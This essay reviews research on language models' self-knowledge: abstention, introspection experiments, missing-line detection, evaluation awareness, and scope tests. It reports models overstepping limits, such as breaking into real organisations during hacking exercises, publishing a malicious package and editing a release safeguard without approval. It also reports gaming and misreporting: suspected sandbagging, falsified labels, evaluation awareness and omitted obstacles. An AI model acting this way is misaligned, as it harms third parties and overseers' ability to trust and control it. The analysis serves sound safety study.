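The older reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning, then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, an instruction describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model, with little increase in unnecessary refusals, which suggests that they could abstain more often than they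 did by default.

Asking a model whether it knows something isn't a reliable test of whether it does. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but said it didn't know when "Do you know the answer?" came before the question. On another question, it said it didn't know when asked only the question, but invented a detailed answer when asked whether it knew. After training for consistency, the model gave matching replies in both cases.

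### What models can report about their own processing

If a network contains a signal of its own uncertainty, the model might base its statements about itself on that signal, or it might only imitate how people talk about themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) distinguished between these possibilities by changing a model's internal state and checking whether its statements changed too.

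Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, recorded a model's internal activity when someone asked it about a word such as "dust", then subtracted the average activity for other words. The difference represents the concept of dust. He added it to the model's activity while asking whether the model noticed an injected thought. To succeed, the model had to report the injection before writing the word, so that it couldn't infer the injection from its own text, and also identify the concept.

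Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Injecting concepts during unrelated yes-or-no questions didn't make it answer "yes" more often, so the injections weren't just making it more agreeable. In one failed trial, with the concept "ocean", it denied noticing anything but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injection.

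In another experiment, which bears more directly on self-correction, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to write it. Normally the model called the word an accident. If Lindsey also added the concept of bread to the network's activity from before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intended. The model was therefore comparing the word with its own earlier internal state. In principle, a model with this ability could tell a slip from a deliberate choice, but it couldn't use the ability to recognise a false belief, because it did intend to write what it believed.

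In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, described a way to read some of this internal activity directly. At each layer $\ell$, the network holds a list of numbers $h_\ell$ for every token. The method measures how a small change in that list would affect the final layer, at the same token and at all later ones, and averages the effect over 1,000 texts:

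$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}} \quad \text{for } t' \ge t$$

Multiplying $h_\ell$ by $J_\ell$ and then applying the network's usual step for choosing output tokens gives a ranked list of words that the current state makes the model more likely to use at some point. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a program with a bug that nobody had mentioned, the list included "ERROR".

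The words also influence what the model does. In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared on the list before Claude answered, and when the researchers replaced its pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. When they asked Claude which sport it was thinking of, it named whichever one they had inserted. Claude's reports about this part of its activity therefore have some basis in what the network is doing.

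The part of Claude's internal activity that it can report on holds a few dozen concepts at a time and makes up less than a tenth of the total. When the researchers suppressed this part, Claude almost completely lost the ability to reason in several steps, but it still spoke fluently and found facts in a passage about as well as before. Anthropic adds that recalling simple facts doesn't depend on it either. A model may state a wrong date without hesitation because it can't report on the process that produced the date, but this is only a guess. Neither study tested whether a model can tell a remembered fact from an invented one.

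The "ERROR" example is suggestive, but it doesn't show how often the word appears when a program has a bug or when it doesn't. The method is also approximate and finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. Anthropic conducted both studies on its own models, though it has released code and a demonstration on open models, so outsiders can check the method.

### Explaining an error afterwards

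After many of the matching tasks about the three exam answers, Lee revealed the true ages and asked the model to explain its choices. DeepSeek V4's explanations were the most self-critical. Of its 114 explanations, 68 contained a form of the word "stereotype", often about its own reasoning, and 108 began by thanking the user. Yet in the basic version of the task, DeepSeek V4 had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence of the six models.

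Lee concludes that a fluent account of an error is no evidence of good judgment. The data support that, but how often each model used the word partly reflects how many errors it had to explain, and Claude Fable 5 made few. GPT-4o was about as inaccurate as DeepSeek V4 but used the word in only 2 of 114 explanations, so much of the difference is probably style.

The paper's subtitle calls these explanations "non-corrective", but the experiment could not show whether they improve later answers, because every session started with no record of earlier ones. Lee proposes presenting the three texts again in a new order within the same conversation, which would be a better test. By then the model would have seen the right answers, so new texts with the same trap would be better still.

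## Whether models recognise the situation they are in

Models often answer questions that lack a necessary detail, as the abstention tests showed. Training may have taught them to answer anyway, or they may not notice that anything is missing. The simplest way to tell which explanation is right is to remove something obvious and ask the model what is missing.

### Missing lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models two copies of a document, one complete and one with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes. For example, if the complete sequence is 117, 121, 125, 129 and the other copy is 117, 125, 129, the answer is 121. A simple program can do this perfectly, and the prompts averaged only 5,000 tokens.

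The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with written reasoning, averaged 71.2 on F1, the score used in GraphWalks. The table shows three models without written reasoning. For the last column, the researchers wrote "missing line" wherever they had deleted something.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average | Average with gaps marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 | 91.4 | 35.7 | 66.9 | 83.3 |
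| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 58.7 | 29.0 | 40.2 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.2 | 45.0 | 31.3 | 35.5 | 52.1 |

Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss deleted lines because of the attention mechanism. A query can match a token that is in the text, but a deleted line leaves nothing to match. As evidence, they cite the finding that models do better when the gaps are marked.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the marker reveals much of the answer. With markers, the model only has to find each one and look up what belongs there, instead of checking every line of the original against the copy. That would be easier for any reader, whatever its architecture. GPT-4.1-mini also scored only 52.1 with every gap marked, so its errors can't all come from having nothing to attend to.

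The researchers also ran the reverse test, inserting lines from Harry Potter at the same rate. The same three models found nearly all of them in poems and scored at least 86.2 on code. But a line from Harry Potter stands out in a code file even to someone who hasn't seen the original. Inserting lines from similar poems or programs would have been a fairer comparison.

Written reasoning raised Gemini's average from 63.6 to 71.2 and Claude's from 66.9 to 69.6, but used about 8,000 extra tokens per answer. Gemini's reasoning was on average 5.7 times as long as the document, and Fu and colleagues suggest that models may have been copying the document to find the gaps. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, perhaps because a long run of missing lines lets them keep copying without interruption.

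All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier. The task is also easier than most real ones, since a lawyer looking for a missing clause rarely has a complete copy of the contract to compare against.

### Missing images and tools

Models sometimes answer as if they had received an input that is missing entirely. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an essay published by Hetzscholdt (2026) and credited to Claude, reports a result from OpenAI. When OpenAI removed the images from its prompts, its reasoning model o3 still gave confident answers about them 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. These figures are second-hand, but if they are right, the large drop between two 2025 models suggests that training can remove much of this behaviour.

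The essay also describes how software can cause the problem. An upload may fail, or a scanned PDF may contain no readable text, and the harness may pass on an empty file without an error message. The model then has only the user's mention of an attachment as evidence of what was sent. The failure would be much easier to notice if the harness reported how much text it had read.

Missing tools pose the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a task needs a web search but the search tool is unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, omitted the tool's absence from its final message ten times as often as Astra did. The test doesn't distinguish a model that overlooked the missing tool from one that noticed and didn't report it.

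The newest models show some evidence of the second kind of failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out "known obstacles" when reporting on their work. Better perception won't prevent the omission if the model had already recognised the obstacle.

### Test or real use

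Evaluation awareness is a model's judgement, right or wrong, that someone is testing it. Testers usually measure it by having a second model search the first model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. This method misses any awareness that the first model doesn't put into words.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same effort setting. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. The tests used six artificial environments, so the suspicion was correct in these cases.

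OpenAI also measured evaluation awareness on more ordinary work, using 54,218 tasks from its staff's use of Codex. Each model continued the conversation while another model simulated the tools. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. In the original conversations, which came from several models, the rate was 0.76%. Some of this awareness may have come from signs that the tools were simulated. A judge shown an original and Astra's simulated version side by side picked the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

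A model that mistakes a test for real use may refuse to attack a practice target, and the testers will then underestimate what it can do. A model that makes the opposite mistake may treat real people and computers as if they were simulated.

Even a model that is good at telling the two apart can be wrong most of the times it suspects a test, because tests are rare in everyday use. Suppose a model suspects a test in 50% of tests and in only 1% of real tasks, and one task in 1,000 is a test. Among 100,000 tasks, it will correctly suspect 50 of the 100 tests and wrongly suspect 999 of the 99,900 real tasks. Only about 5% of its suspicions are then correct. (These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever tests make up a small enough share of what a model does.)

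A model that correctly suspects it is being tested may behave well only when it thinks someone is watching. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo doesn't regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment, because Astra often remarked that it was being tested and the testing lasted only three days.

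OpenAI checked whether awareness could explain Astra's better behaviour in the Codex simulation. Astra committed 34 serious violations, such as deleting data without asking, which was 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had expressed awareness, Astra committed 57% fewer. Expressed awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, but unexpressed awareness still could. OpenAI reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and can do more without writing out its reasoning.

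GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to its system card. Mowshowitz suspects that it recognised some tests of biological knowledge and did worse on them as a result. He bases this partly on a slight drop in its scores, which could easily have other causes, and one outside tester found large improvements in the model's biological abilities.

### Three real organisations

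In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

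All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but internet access was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company running the tests. The models therefore started with a false belief that came from their instructions. Anthropic adds that such exercises often include realistic details, so a target's realistic appearance isn't clear evidence that it is real.

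In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name online. It broke into the company's system and extracted data including login credentials. In all four runs it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it continued the attack. In two of them it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

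Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. Early on, the model reasoned that on the real internet this would be an attack and "NOT okay". But it then persuaded itself that the internet wasn't real. It didn't recognise the real organisations vouching for the security of its connections, and it took the computers' correct 2026 date as proof that someone had staged the environment.

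Mythos 5 probably found them suspicious because they were newer than its training data. By that reasoning, though, every real task after a model's cutoff date would look staged. The model also had evidence that the situation was real, since it had to find a working email provider to register an account and had tried to raise money for a phone number. Anthropic thinks a person would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an exercise. When automated security scanners began installing the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors and never reconsidered.

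An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, assuming that everything it reached was simulated. It later noticed that the compromised machine belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped without being prompted.

Mythos 5 and, for most of its run, the research model misperceived the boundary. Mythos 5 had considered the correct explanation and rejected it on poor evidence, so more reasoning alone wouldn't necessarily have helped. Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real and carried on. In two runs it may have misjudged what it had permission to attack, or merely found an excuse to continue. In its general analysis, Anthropic attributes all such persistence to the assumption that the real system was part of the challenge, but when describing the four runs individually,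 it reports that reasoning in only two.

Only the newest of the three models stopped. Anthropic calls this consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warns that three separate incidents aren't a controlled comparison. The models faced different tasks, and an unrelated cloud account may have been a clearer clue than anything Mythos 5 saw. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It has an interest in that conclusion, though the false statement in the prompt gives it some support. Anthropic also thinks that clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

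### Seeing a boundary and crossing it

Better information can help a model that misperceives a boundary, but a model that sees the boundary and crosses it needs different training or outside controls. Some of OpenAI's tests distinguish these two cases fairly well because they begin just after the model has run into a restriction. The table gives failure rates at maximum reasoning effort.

| Situation | Failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
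|---|---|---|---|
| A second model has blocked a command as unsafe | Retrying a similar command or evading the block | 5% | 0% |
| The computer has shown a warning or denied access | Looking for a way around it | 64% | 19% |
| A hard hacking task, with an easier flag hidden outside the assigned target | Making a substantial attack on the wrong target | 55.4% | 0% |

In the first two tests, the restriction is already in the model's context, so a failure is good evidence that the model crossed a boundary. Astra's 19% therefore reflects more than poor perception, though OpenAI notes that most of these situations had low stakes.

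OpenAI built the third test after the Hugging Face incident and advertised it more than the others. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra reports that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. The system card gives a higher figure for Sol, 55.4%, which may come from a different effort setting, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Astra solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs, so it nearly always failed without trying the shortcut.

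OpenAI didn't train Astra on copies of this test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and the result suggests that this training carried over. But the test covers only two planted targets, and OpenAI warns that a rate of zero doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit in real use. Astra's reasoning also contained many remarks about how the test worked, mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible, and a model that suspects a trap may behave better than it otherwise would.

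The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a much less favourable result in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AISI gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in which internet access appeared to be on by accident, but other models simulated everything Astra could reach. AISI also switched off the safeguards designed to block supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people use. Astra carried out these attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

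When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra went out of bounds in 60 of 499 samples (12%). When they prohibited it more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. So most violations depended on an unclear boundary. This matches OpenAI's finding that misbehaviour in coding tasks generally comes from eagerness to finish and from treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed.

AISI examined a group of runs that were especially likely to go out of bounds, and Astra's reasoning considered the limits of the task in all of them. It often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages, in some cases after recognising them as automated. Going ahead in this way is closer to knowingly crossing a boundary than to failing to notice one.

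Astra also frequently considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes identified real flaws in the simulation. The result is less worrying if Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated. AISI was still running experiments to test this, but pointed to earlier incidents in which models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of bounds, as Mythos 5 did.

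Astra also crossed boundaries in the simulated Codex work, though rarely. In one case, a user asked it to release emergency changes from an unreviewed version of the code. A safeguard allowed releases only from the main version, so Astra edited the release script to make an exception and tried again. The user hadn't approved changing the safeguard.

Later in September, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what kind of work it had done. This doesn't establish whether GPT-6.1 misread its limits or ignored them, but it shows that a 0% rate on one test of scope in early September didn't ensure that the next version would stay within scope as well as OpenAI wanted.

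OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead. According to its system card, it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those involving work over many steps. But GPT-6 Astra did well on OpenAI's own scope tests and poorly in AISI's simulation, so the similar results don't show how GPT-6.2 would behave when nobody has stated the boundary. Mowshowitz sees the similar scores as a step backwards, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.
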